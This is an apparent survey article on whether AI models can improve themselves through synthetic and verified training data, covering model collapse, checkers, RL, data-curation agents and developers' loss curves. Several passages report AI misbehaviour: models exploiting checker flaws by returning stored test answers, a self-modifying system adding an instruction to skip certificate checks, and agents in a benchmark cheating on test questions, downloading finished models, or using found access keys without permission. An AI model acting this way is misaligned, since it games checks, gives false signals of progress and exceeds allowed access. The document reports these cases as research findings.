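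The damage was steady but mild, far from the gibberish that OPT-125m produced. These models had already trained on trillions of real tokens, and three billion synthetic ones changed them little. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that successful self-improvement depends on pipelines in which people supply outside intelligence. Their experiment supports this for unguided writing but did not test rewriting or checked answers.

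*Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that unguided self-training can sometimes help. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, generated about 5 million tokens without any prompt and was then trained on this text for up to 40 passes. It improved on reasoning, mathematics and programming tests. Training on the same amount of ordinary text brought no gain in mathematics and made its programming worse. Some of the gains from self-training lasted, but the largest gain in mathematics appeared early and then faded.

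The same procedure gave Llama 3.2 1B only small gains on comprehension tests and made its programming substantially worse. Qwen2.5-0.5B improved most when trained on its own text, less on text from a larger model in the same family, and still less on text from the newer and stronger Qwen3-8B. Text from Llama often made it worse. Alemohammad and colleagues suggest that self-training brings out abilities a model already has but seldom uses. If so, one round might provide most of the benefit. The team did not test a second round.

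Nakamura's team used a peak learning rate at least 60 times higher than the other study's and about five times as many training tokens per round. A small adjustment to a model may strengthen what it does well before the loss of other knowledge becomes noticeable, but nobody has tested this by varying these settings on the same model. A developer who wanted to stop training at the best moment would also need a test to identify it, and that test would be an outside signal.

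Alemohammad's team also measured how much training text their models could reproduce. After self-training, the number of prose passages that Pythia-6.9B, another open model, could complete word for word fell from about 540 to 34, while its score on a set of science questions rose by about 2.5 points. Exact passages are an extreme case of rare data, so the model got worse if collapse is defined as losing rare data, even though it improved by another definition. Forgetting these passages may help privacy, but self-training could also remove rare facts that people need.

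### A developer who controls the loop

Developers can avoid the worst forms of collapse by keeping the original corpus and adding synthetic text to it, as the best rewriting recipes already do. They can also label their own models' output and limit its share. Synthetic text from the web is harder to manage because nobody records which model wrote it. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) notes that most known remedies assume that the developer controls the loop, knows the generator or has labels for the synthetic text.

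A large corpus makes sampling error negligible for common material, but not for rare material. It also doesn't reduce errors caused by a model's limitations or its preference for likely words. Using several generators may reduce these errors, since different models have different gaps. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2026) finds that fine-tuning on synthetic text from varied sources preserves more diversity in a model's output.

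Model collapse does not show that repeated training on model-generated data must make models worse, because a developer can compare each new model with its predecessor on held-out human text and discard the new one if it is worse. If the old model and the original data are still available, a failed round uses time and compute but causes no lasting loss of ability. However, this protection depends on how well the comparison detects losses. A benchmark average would miss the slow loss of uncommon languages, obscure facts or unusual styles unless the developer tests for them separately.

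## Verified self-generated data

Developers can detect a bad round of training by comparing each new model with its predecessor, but the comparison doesn't improve the next round. They can get more from a model's output by checking each answer and training only on those that pass.

### Generate, check, train

The basic algorithm has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each of many questions.
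2. A checker accepts or rejects each answer.
3. The developer trains the model on the accepted answers.
4. The new model answers the questions again, and the cycle repeats.

STaR, a method from 2022, is an early way of training a model on its own checked output. As *Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya et al., 2025) describes it, the model reasons step by step, a filter removes solutions with wrong final answers, and the developer fine-tunes the original model on the rest. For questions the model gets wrong, the developer also supplies the correct answer and has the model work backwards to an explanation.

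Suppose a model gets 20% of its answers right, and the checker passes 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the checker passes 190 of the 200 right ones and 80 of the 800 wrong ones. The training set therefore has 270 answers, about 70% of them correct.

The result of the next round depends on whether the checker's mistakes are random. If they are, a model as accurate as its training set will be right 70% of the time, and the next training set will be 96% correct. If the checker always makes the same mistakes, the wrong answers that passed before will pass again, so the second training set will still be 70% correct and progress will stop after one round.

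The overall figure can also hide a lack of progress on hard questions. Suppose the model gets 40% right on the easier half of the questions and none on the harder half. The training set is still 70% correct, but all 50 accepted answers to hard questions are wrong.

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards extends this algorithm by also learning from the answers that fail. In the version that *ReSyn* (2026) describes, a verifier scores each of a group of answers 1 or 0, and training makes those that score 0 less likely. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm of this kind, the weight of answer i is its advantage,

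A_i = (r_i − r̄)/σ,

where r_i is the answer's score, and r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in its group. If two answers out of eight are right, each right answer gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the questions just beyond a model's ability therefore teach it nothing.

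Failed answers help expose bad steps that sometimes appear in successful ones. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) shows that GRPO encourages a step if it is more common among the right answers to a question than among the wrong ones. If a faulty step appears in one of two right answers and five of six wrong ones, GRPO discourages it. Training only on the right answers would teach the model to copy the step, because half of them contain it.

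### Where self-checking stops helping

A model can act as its own checker if it is better at judging answers than at writing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this advantage with the generation-verification gap,

gap = J(accepted answers) − J(all answers),

where J is the average true score. In the example above, the gap is about 50 percentage points. The relative gap divides this by the room for improvement, which gives 50/80, or 63%.

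Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, using each model's own judgements to filter its answers. On mathematics problems, the smallest models had almost no gap, so they could not improve themselves this way. With the more stable checking methods, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute. When one model wrote the answers and another checked them, a stronger checker widened the gap, but a stronger writer narrowed it because its mistakes were harder to spot. A data loop that improves both the writer and the checker would therefore have opposing effects on the gap.

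The gap also depends on the task. It stayed below one percentage point on trivia questions, probably because a model that does not know a fact cannot recognise it either. On small sudoku puzzles, whose solutions can be checked with a few simple rules, only the largest models benefited. Smaller models could not apply the rules reliably enough to check their own work. Qwen2-72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering its answers added another 17 points.

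With repeated self-training, the gap on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as quickly in models with 72 billion parameters as in those with 7 billion. Some of the first-round improvement in the smaller models came only from learning the required answer format.

The sharpening account from Huang and Block, in which a model learns to give straight away the answer it would have picked from many, predicts a similar limit. Let y* be the answer the model itself rates highest, and let π(y*|x) be the probability that it gives this answer to question x. The number of samples needed for sharpening grows with the coverage coefficient,

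C = E[1/π(y*|x)],

averaged over questions. C is 100 if the preferred answer turns up once in 100 attempts, and a million if it turns up once in a million.

Sharpening stops once the model reliably gives its preferred answer. In practice, it also fails if that answer is too rare to find, although Huang and Block prove that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can sometimes overcome this problem. The generation-verification account predicts that gains will stop when the model's judgements no longer separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Song and colleagues' results fit both accounts. After several rounds, their models did better than before with a few attempts per question but worse with many, perhaps because the models had wrongly rejected rare correct answers.

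### What an imperfect checker teaches

An outside checker can help a model improve beyond what its own judgement allows, but the checker's errors then limit how far it can improve. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses this in a linear model with true weights θ*. The checker has its own estimate of the weights, θ_c, and accepts an example if the label is close enough to what θ_c predicts.

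In a single round, filtering reduces random error but pulls the model towards the checker's bias, so the model improves only if the reduction in error outweighs the added bias. Over many rounds, the model converges to θ_c, the checker's estimate of the parameters. The expected squared distance between the model and θ_c shrinks by a constant factor each round, apart from sampling noise that vanishes as the datasets grow. A stricter checker speeds up convergence but does not change the endpoint.

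Suppose the true value of a single weight is 10, the model's estimate starts at 6, and the checker's value for it is 11. The estimate passes 10 as it rises towards 11, so the error falls from 4 to about zero and then grows to 1. A developer who stopped near 10 would have a better model than one who continued. If the estimate had started at 10.5, moving it to 11 would have doubled the error from 0.5 to 1.

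Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own output, each time using only the tenth of the images that a checker rated most realistic. On a standard measure of image error, the best model reached 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. But the checker used for this result had been trained on those 60,000 images, so its selections added information that was not in the generator's original training data. With weaker checkers, the generator stopped improving early or got worse.

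Amin and colleagues ask how much outside help is needed if the checker is perfect. In each round, their algorithm samples k answers per question and keeps the correct ones. It sends the questions that are still unsolved to an outside source, such as a person, who needs to get only a fraction β of them right. They prove that the model eventually answers nearly every training question correctly. For an error rate of ε, it is enough to run

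T = ln(2/ε)/β + 2α/(βε) + 1

rounds, where α is the total weight given to the outside answers in each round. If the outside source is right 10% of the time and both ε and α are 0.01, this comes to 74 rounds. With 10,000 questions, each round needs about 180 attempts per question.

Weak data is enough here because the checker identifies the questions the model still gets wrong, and one correct answer quickly outweighs the earlier wrong ones. But the outside source has to solve a tenth of the remaining questions, however hard they are. The theorem also covers only the training questions, so it does not show that the model will do well on new ones.

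Even a perfectly accurate checker can be too strict. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studies a linear model that generates labels with added noise and a checker that accepts those within a distance δ of the true value. If the model adds little noise, most accepted labels are ones it already predicted well, so it learns little from them. More noise produces some labels that are better than the model's own predictions, and the checker can pick these out. Too much noise leaves too few labels the checker accepts. The corresponding setting in language models is the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the answers are.

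When training updates all the weights and δ is smaller than the noise, the original error's contribution shrinks roughly in proportion to (δ/noise)^4. Halving δ therefore cuts it to about a sixteenth, provided that enough examples still pass. When training updates only some of the weights, as in many lightweight fine-tuning methods, errors in the frozen weights remain and affect which examples pass. In that case, tightening the check helps at first but eventually makes the model worse.

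### Experiments over several rounds

*Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (Costello, Guo and colleagues, 2025) ran the basic algorithm, checking solutions against known correct answers. In each round, a Gemma 2 model wrote ten solutions to every GSM8K training problem, and the researchers fine-tuned it on 2,000 correct ones. They replaced the training set each round and kept its size constant, so the gains did not come from accumulating more data. The table shows the percentage of 500 test questions the model solved in one attempt and the percentage it solved at least once in 20 attempts.

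| Round | 2B model, one attempt | 2B model, 20 attempts | 9B model, one attempt | 9B model, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.9 | 76.0 | 66.4 | 88.4 |
| 1 | 52.5 | 83.0 | 81.1 | 90.0 |
| 2 | 56.0 | 83.0 | 82.3 | 89.4 |
| 3 | 56.9 | 83.2 | 82.4 | 90.2 |
| 4 | 57.6 | 83.2 | | |

The models did not collapse, even though each round's data completely replaced the previous round's. But the first round produced two thirds of the smaller model's gain and over 90% of the larger one's. The test required an exact answer format, so part of the early gain may have come from learning it. On competition programming problems, the smaller model's single-attempt score rose only from 0.90% to 1.14% over four rounds.

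The smaller model's own solutions were surprisingly good training data. Training on 2,000 of them raised its score to 52.5%, compared with 45.5% for the same number of human-written solutions and 54.0% for solutions by the larger Gemma model. A model may learn more easily from reasoning in its own style.

Training on checked answers can also help models solve longer problems than those they practised on. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. After reinforcement learning on these pairs, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 69.4% on chains of three problems, compared with 40.3% after training on single problems. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement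 learning, their models could solve puzzles with more numbers, and use different arrangements of operations, than they had seen in training.

Self-play systems generate the questions as well. In Absolute Zero (2025), one model writes programming tasks and solves them, and a Python interpreter checks the results. In R-Zero (2025), one copy of a model writes questions for another, and the solver's most common answer counts as correct. Both systems reward questions of medium difficulty, because a question that the solver always or never gets right has no effect on training. Unlike Absolute Zero's interpreter, R-Zero's majority vote adds no outside check, so R-Zero faces the limits of sharpening.

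### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

In the Gemma experiment, the 20-attempt score hardly changed after the first round, which suggests that later rounds mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this is true of reinforcement learning generally. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and usually overtook them. Within 128 attempts per problem, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of one set of mathematics problems than its trained version did.

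Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest arithmetic problems it had solved and found at least one sound solution for 24. Distillation from a stronger model did increase the number of problems a model could solve. *OMEGA* (2025) supports their view, finding that models trained on two mathematical skills separately usually failed on problems that needed both.

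One reply, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), disputes the measure. It argues that an attempt should count only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct, and that reinforcement learning does promote correct reasoning.

Other replies come from experiments that control what the model has already learned. Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small Transformer on random sequences of rules for rewriting strings of symbols, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reducing a string to a target symbol. Applying one rule at a time would have exceeded the length limit on the harder problems, so the model had to combine several rules into one step. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of the 32 test problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems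 within 16 attempts.

Training only on accepted answers improved results faster at first but then levelled off. It produced many shortcuts, but most broke the rules, while reinforcement learning increasingly favoured valid ones. Qwen3-4B showed a similar effect when simplifying logic circuits. It learned valid shortcuts that its starting version rarely found even in 1,024 attempts, and applied one that training had never required. These shortcuts combine steps the models already knew, so the experiments show that reinforcement learning can build new procedures, but not that it can supply missing knowledge.

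In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides, arguing that reinforcement learning can extend what a model does only if the model sometimes produces a complete solution during training. Qu taught small language models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit. The models then had to apply two to four operations in a row. The table shows how often they succeeded in one attempt.

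| Model and earlier training | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, each operation separately | 0% | 0% |
| The same, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% | 45.2% |
| The same, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% | 98.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B, each operation separately | 0% | 47.6% |

Qwen could perform each operation perfectly but never combined the two correctly, so it had no successes to learn from. Gemma did just as badly on the test problems, but it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which was enough to start the process.

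Several other results fit this explanation. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's skill from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts, but had no effect if the model had never seen a combined example. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning did not improve 128-attempt scores on familiar problems but clearly improved them on problems slightly harder than those in pretraining. The effect also depends on earlier training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning lowered the 32-attempt score, while applying reinforcement learning directly to a partly pretrained model raised it.

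When a model never solves a problem, a little outside help may be enough. Cai and colleagues gave their models 20 worked solutions from a teacher before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning, choosing problems at the edge of what each model could do. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. A leading model with no stronger teacher would have to get this help from people or a long search.

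The distinction between adding abilities and making them reliable is also less clear on long problems. Suppose a proof takes 40 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time. It would complete the proof about once in a trillion attempts. If training raises the success rate to 95% per step, the model would complete it about once in eight attempts. The base model could already do every step, but only the trained model can find the proof in practice.

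In 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that training only makes models more consistent at solving problems people have already solved. They do not directly test Yue and colleagues' claim, because that would require giving the base model the same problems, tools and number of attempts. Long searches and automatic checking also contributed to the systems' success. A data loop depends less on whether the base model could in theory have produced a proof than on whether the system can find the proof, check it and train on it.

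### Cheap checks and flawed checks

Reinforcement learning has worked best in fields with automatic checks. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes the standard method as limited to tasks such as mathematics and competitive programming, and *SARL* (2026) identifies the need for objective answers as a bottleneck elsewhere. Speed is part of the reason. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a computer may be able to check them all in minutes, while a person who spends five minutes on each would need about 83 hours.

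Hard problems also require a more accurate checker. If only one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the checker from the first example, which passes 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, would produce a training set that is less than 1% correct. For the set to be 70% correct, the checker could pass only about one in 2,500 wrong answers. Proof checkers can meet that standard if the problem is stated correctly, and thorough software tests sometimes can. A human or AI judge of essays or research plans is unlikely to meet it.

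Training also teaches a model to exploit flaws in the checker, because it rewards any answer that passes. For example, a program might recognise the test inputs and return stored answers instead of solving the general problem. If a model properly solves a task once in 10,000 attempts but finds such a trick once in 100, about 99% of the accepted answers will use the trick. Models are therefore most likely to exploit a checker on the hardest problems, where a data loop could improve them most.

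Song and colleagues saw a mild version of this when a model repeatedly compared its answers in pairs and kept the winners. Later rounds helped less, because the remaining wrong answers were increasingly ones the model misjudged. Combining checks helps only if they make different mistakes. For Qwen2-72B, accepting only answers that passed all three self-checks gave a gap of 3.7 percentage points, compared with 2.1 to 2.5 for each check alone.

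*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) warns that acceptance scores can rise while true correctness falls. It also describes an experiment in which a bad test did lasting damage to an AI system that could rewrite its own instructions. The test involved websites whose security certificates no recognised authority had issued, and the system added an instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tests.

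## AI systems that do data research, and signs of a speed-up

A model that devises a better filter for training data can improve every later training set, while writing checked answers improves only one. In 2026, several groups tested whether AI agents can do this kind of research. An agent is a language model that writes programs, runs them and acts on the results. Patel and Han report that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested that ideas about data suit automated researchers because experiments can easily test them. An agent can change only the training text, train a small model for a few minutes and read off a score.

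### Choosing the training data

In *AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), agents selected about 2.6% of the documents in ClimbMix, a 400-billion-token web corpus that Nvidia had already filtered and balanced. The agents could use each document's length, topic, variety of phrasing and predictability. An agent wrote a selection program, the system trained four copies of a 125-million-parameter model on a sample of the chosen documents, and the agent saw the result before writing the next program. A search of 200 steps took about 130 GPU-hours of training.

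The best programs did more than apply a simple cutoff. One chose a third of the training set at random to keep it varied, then filled the rest by comparing documents three at a time and keeping the best. It favoured predictable text only if the phrasing was also varied, to avoid selecting repetitive boilerplate.

The table shows the loss on held-out ClimbMix text, in bits per byte, for models of three sizes. Lower is better.

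| Selection method | 125M | 897M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.9484 | 0.7346 | 0.7055 |
| Better of two agent recipes | 0.9475 | 0.7334 | 0.7064 |
| RegMix, a method for balancing topics | 0.9550 | 0.7401 | 0.7124 |
| DCLM quality classifier | 0.9954 | 0.7766 | 0.7499 |

The agents beat the human-designed methods, but so did random choice. The test text came from ClimbMix itself, so the test favoured a random sample over any filter that changes the mix of documents. Judging by how fast loss falls between model sizes, the agents' largest advantage over random choice was equivalent to about 4% more compute, and it disappeared at 1.3 billion parameters. On a set of 22 benchmark tasks, the gains were not statistically significant. By comparison, switching from an older corpus to ClimbMix, which people designed, cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 27%. ClimbMix may already have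 been so clean that the agents could improve it only slightly.

Kang, Li and colleagues found larger gains with fine-tuning data in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026). Their agents had ten rounds to pick 10,000 examples from 665,000 to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. The agents could not alter the model, the training method or the tests, and an automatic check rejected datasets that overlapped with the test questions.

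| Training examples | Average score on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8 |
| 10,000 at random | 31.9 |
| 10,000 chosen by ICONS, a published method | 33.3 |
| 10,000 chosen by LESS, another published method | 33.6 |
| 10,000 chosen by Codex with GPT-5.4 | 33.3 |
| 10,000 chosen by Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 33.7 |
| The same agent, told to adapt published methods | 34.0 |
| All 665,000 | 37.1 |

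The agents therefore matched methods that specialists had designed. However, they saw the benchmark scores after every round, and only the best round of each session counted. The best of ten random selections scored 32.5, so some of the agents' lead over the random average comes from having ten tries.

Without further guidance, Claude Code mostly adjusted how many examples came from each source, and tried a new kind of method in only 27% of rounds. Giving it a list of strategies or summaries of research papers changed its plans more than the programs it wrote. When the instructions required it to adapt a published method in every round, that share rose to 67%. In the best of these sessions, it chose examples on which the model had a high loss, then removed the most extreme ones as probable noise. The resulting 10,000 examples gave a score of 34.9, slightly above the 34.5 that ICONS reached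 with 100,000. But a different rule, which required the agent to justify each change with evidence from earlier runs, lowered the average to 32.9.

Average scores kept rising as the team lengthened the sessions from 10 rounds to 50. So when good data is scarce, a developer could use spare compute to search for a better selection of data, as well as to repeat and rewrite it.

### Writing data and training models

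Agents can also write training examples. *Autodata* (2026), from Meta's FAIR lab and unrelated to the similarly named system above, describes an agent that writes synthetic data, inspects and tests it, and revises its recipe. Its data gave better results than ordinary synthetic data in computer science, legal reasoning and mathematics. Training the agent to do this work brought a larger improvement. This is a small version of the data loop, in which a system gets better at making data as well as using it. But the same criteria guided both the data and the agent's training, so any flaw in them would affect both.

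*PostTrainBench* (2026) tests more of the process. An agent receives a small base model (one with no post-training) and a benchmark to improve. It has ten hours on one Nvidia H100 chip and must find or write all the training data. The full test covers four base models and seven benchmarks, from school arithmetic to health advice. *ANDES* (2026) notes that models trained by leading agents still fell well short of the versions post-trained by the models' own developers, and identifies preparing good data as the main bottleneck. The developers had no ten-hour limit, so the comparison is weak evidence of how agents would do with equal resources.

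Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading finished models instead of training their own, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. A data loop that accepted such results would record progress without improving its data.

Later systems give the agent more structure. *DataMaster* (2026) searches for and builds datasets. According to *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), DataMaster keeps a tree of alternative attempts, a shared pool of useful sources and a record of what worked. *ANDES* adds a tool that writes new examples in response to reports on the model's weaknesses, and *TrainExplorer* (2026) separates choosing a strategy from carrying it out.

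RSI-Dojo and *RSI-Prime* (2026) aim to improve the agent's own model. RSI-Dojo generates practice tasks in post-training. The RSI-Prime team fine-tuned GLM-5.3, an open model, on examples of post-training work, then had it train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. They acknowledge that their examples included material related to HumanEval, one of the programming tests, so the result on that test is unreliable.

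In PostTrainBench, the agent knows which test score it has to improve. The BETR experiments showed that matching data to a known test can raise the score on that test while lowering scores on others. Doing well on PostTrainBench is therefore weaker evidence that an agent can build a general pretraining corpus.

### Research without a score

All these tests gave the agent a score to improve, but much research has no such score. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested models on both kinds of work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that current models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains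 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Greenblatt's point holds best when someone has already chosen a good measure of success. For now, agents seem better at improving a dataset against a given test than at deciding what to test.

### Pretraining loss at OpenAI and Anthropic

If AI systems were already speeding up data research, the effect might show in developers' records. In November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The geometric mean probability of the correct token thus rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

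The loss hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then started to fall again with GPT-5.3, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). Cotra and Denain found the sharp change of pace in February 2026 by fitting two straight lines to the record, excluding OpenAI's newest internal model. The steeper line covers less than a year, so it depends on only a few models.

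These figures can't be converted into a compute-equivalent gain, because the loss floor for this code is unknown. With the 2022 scaling constants, halving the gap between the loss and the floor takes about 90 times the compute. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would then be equivalent to using about 3 times the compute if the floor were zero, 19 times if it were 0.5, and 270 times if it were 0.65. These factors are only illustrative, because the constants come from web text.

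In December, Kaplan responded with Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese outlet 机器之心. Loss drops markedly with the November model. The two companies' losses are not directly comparable, because loss depends on the test text and on how the model divides text into tokens.

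Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capability to algorithmic progress. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the most capable of their time, which suggests that larger training runs are not the main cause of the growth. But "algorithmic progress" usually includes better data, so it is unclear from his remark how much of the growth came from data. He also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it to find and test improvements.

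### What could explain the faster fall

OpenAI may simply have been catching up. On the discussion site LessWrong, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) proposes this as the default explanation, which any other should have to beat. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem. A model known as Spud, from around March 2026, combined two years of ordinary human research, and OpenAI then used compute it previously couldn't use well. GPT-6.2 Astra came about five or six months after Spud, which was enough time for another large training run.

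The figures are compatible with delayed progress. If the model with a loss of 0.76 dates from the second half of 2026, the loss has fallen by an average of a little over 0.04 a year since GPT-4, about a quarter of the 0.156 a year since February 2026. Delayed progress would make 2023 to 2025 look too slow and 2026 too fast. The fast period would also be temporary, so the theory will become less plausible if the loss keeps falling this fast through 2027. A recovery at OpenAI alone would not explain the drop in Anthropic's November model, though that is only one model.

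More compute, rather than better methods, could explain part of the fall. OpenAI's chart does not show training compute, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same losses plotted against it. Raschka also expects some future gains to come from unglamorous work on data, such as deciding how much code to include.

A change in the proportion of code would matter especially here, because OpenAI's test consists of code. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that newer models train with more emphasis on code. If so, the fall in loss would partly reflect a closer match between training and test data, which is a real gain from data but a narrower one than the chart suggests. Ivanov tested this concern on 19 open models and found that their losses on code, web text and other material rose and fell together, and that the choice of text made little difference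 to the results. This weakens the objection, but a model can still have an advantage on OpenAI's code if it trained on similar code from the same company.

The tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, may also distort the results. OpenAI adopted one with a larger vocabulary for GPT-4o, and its chart may not correct for the change. A larger vocabulary divides the same text into fewer tokens, and each one is harder to predict. If the new tokenizer needed 5% fewer tokens for the same code, a model no better than GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. An uncorrected change would hide progress around 2024 and make the later bend look sharper. It would not produce the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed tokenizers again.

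The test sample is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges. Ord worries that the curve's shape may be an artefact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this. Every model was tested on the same text, so an unusually easy or hard sample would shift all the losses in the same direction, and the effect would partly cancel out in comparisons between models. A small sample could still produce lower losses for models that happened to train on similar programs.

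Neither company has published a comparison that isolates the effect of data. Such a comparison would require training the same model on an old corpus and a new one with equal compute, as Patel and Han did at a much smaller scale, and testing both versions on several kinds of text. Better data, better algorithms and more compute could each have contributed to the fall, but the published records are not enough to determine how much each contributed.

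### What the loss leaves out

Pretraining loss measures a base model before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't reflect any improvement from that later training. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of general capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

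Even a loss measured after reinforcement learning could fail to reflect most of the gain, because it averages over every token, while success on a task may depend on only a few. Suppose that one token in 1,000 determines whether a solution takes the right approach, and training raises the probability of the right choice from 50% to 95%. The loss at that token falls by 0.64, but the average loss by only 0.0006. As the 40-step proof example showed, the same improvement at every step can turn near-certain failure into occasional success.

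The loss records can therefore reflect better filters, rewritten text and other improvements to the pretraining corpus, but not the checked answers and practice tasks that models produce for reinforcement learning. This omission is probably large, since Ivanov found that open models kept improving at about half the usual pace even when their pretraining loss stayed the same.

### The pace of progress at Anthropic

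Capability measures include these later stages. METR's staff studied Anthropic's internal evidence for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Their central estimate was that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). They thought AI's contribution to research had probably caused most of the speed-up. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check that judgement or see what part data played.

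In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out what the estimate would imply. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Training compute also contributes to progress, so if its growth is unchanged, efficiency must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. Cotra assumes that research output is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by experimental compute, so with no extra compute, labour would have to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner.

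Anthropic's staff informally estimated the figure at about 12, which is close, but the agreement is weak support. The same reasoning gives a much smaller figure if overall progress rose by a factor of only 1.3, and both the square-root rule and the staff's estimates are uncertain.

Reinforcement learning is a competing explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) replied to METR's assessment by saying that OpenAI's pace of progress had also roughly doubled that year, when it introduced reasoning models. Reinforcement learning trains these models to write out long chains of steps before they answer. Coding agents were then too weak to have caused that speed-up. Anthropic's pace changed only in late 2025, so it may have received the same one-time boost later.

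Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports part of this account. The earlier speed-up coincided with heavier reinforcement learning and more compute at the time of use. It did not appear on WeirdML, a benchmark that allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent training had not focused on those conditions. Data would still matter under this explanation, because reinforcement learning needs tasks and ways to check the answers. But reinforcement learning and compute at the time of use cannot explain why OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026.

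## Whether a data loop would speed up or run down

Progress at leading AI developers sped up in 2026, which could be a temporary boost or the start of a loop that keeps accelerating. Most attempts to tell the two apart use a model of research that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to explain economic growth.

### The returns to research

Let S be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how little compute it needs for a given result, and let E now stand for research effort. In the model, the growth rate of S is

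(dS/dt)/S = k·E^λ·S^(−β),

where k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the removal of duplicated web text as an example of an easy gain that the field has already used up.

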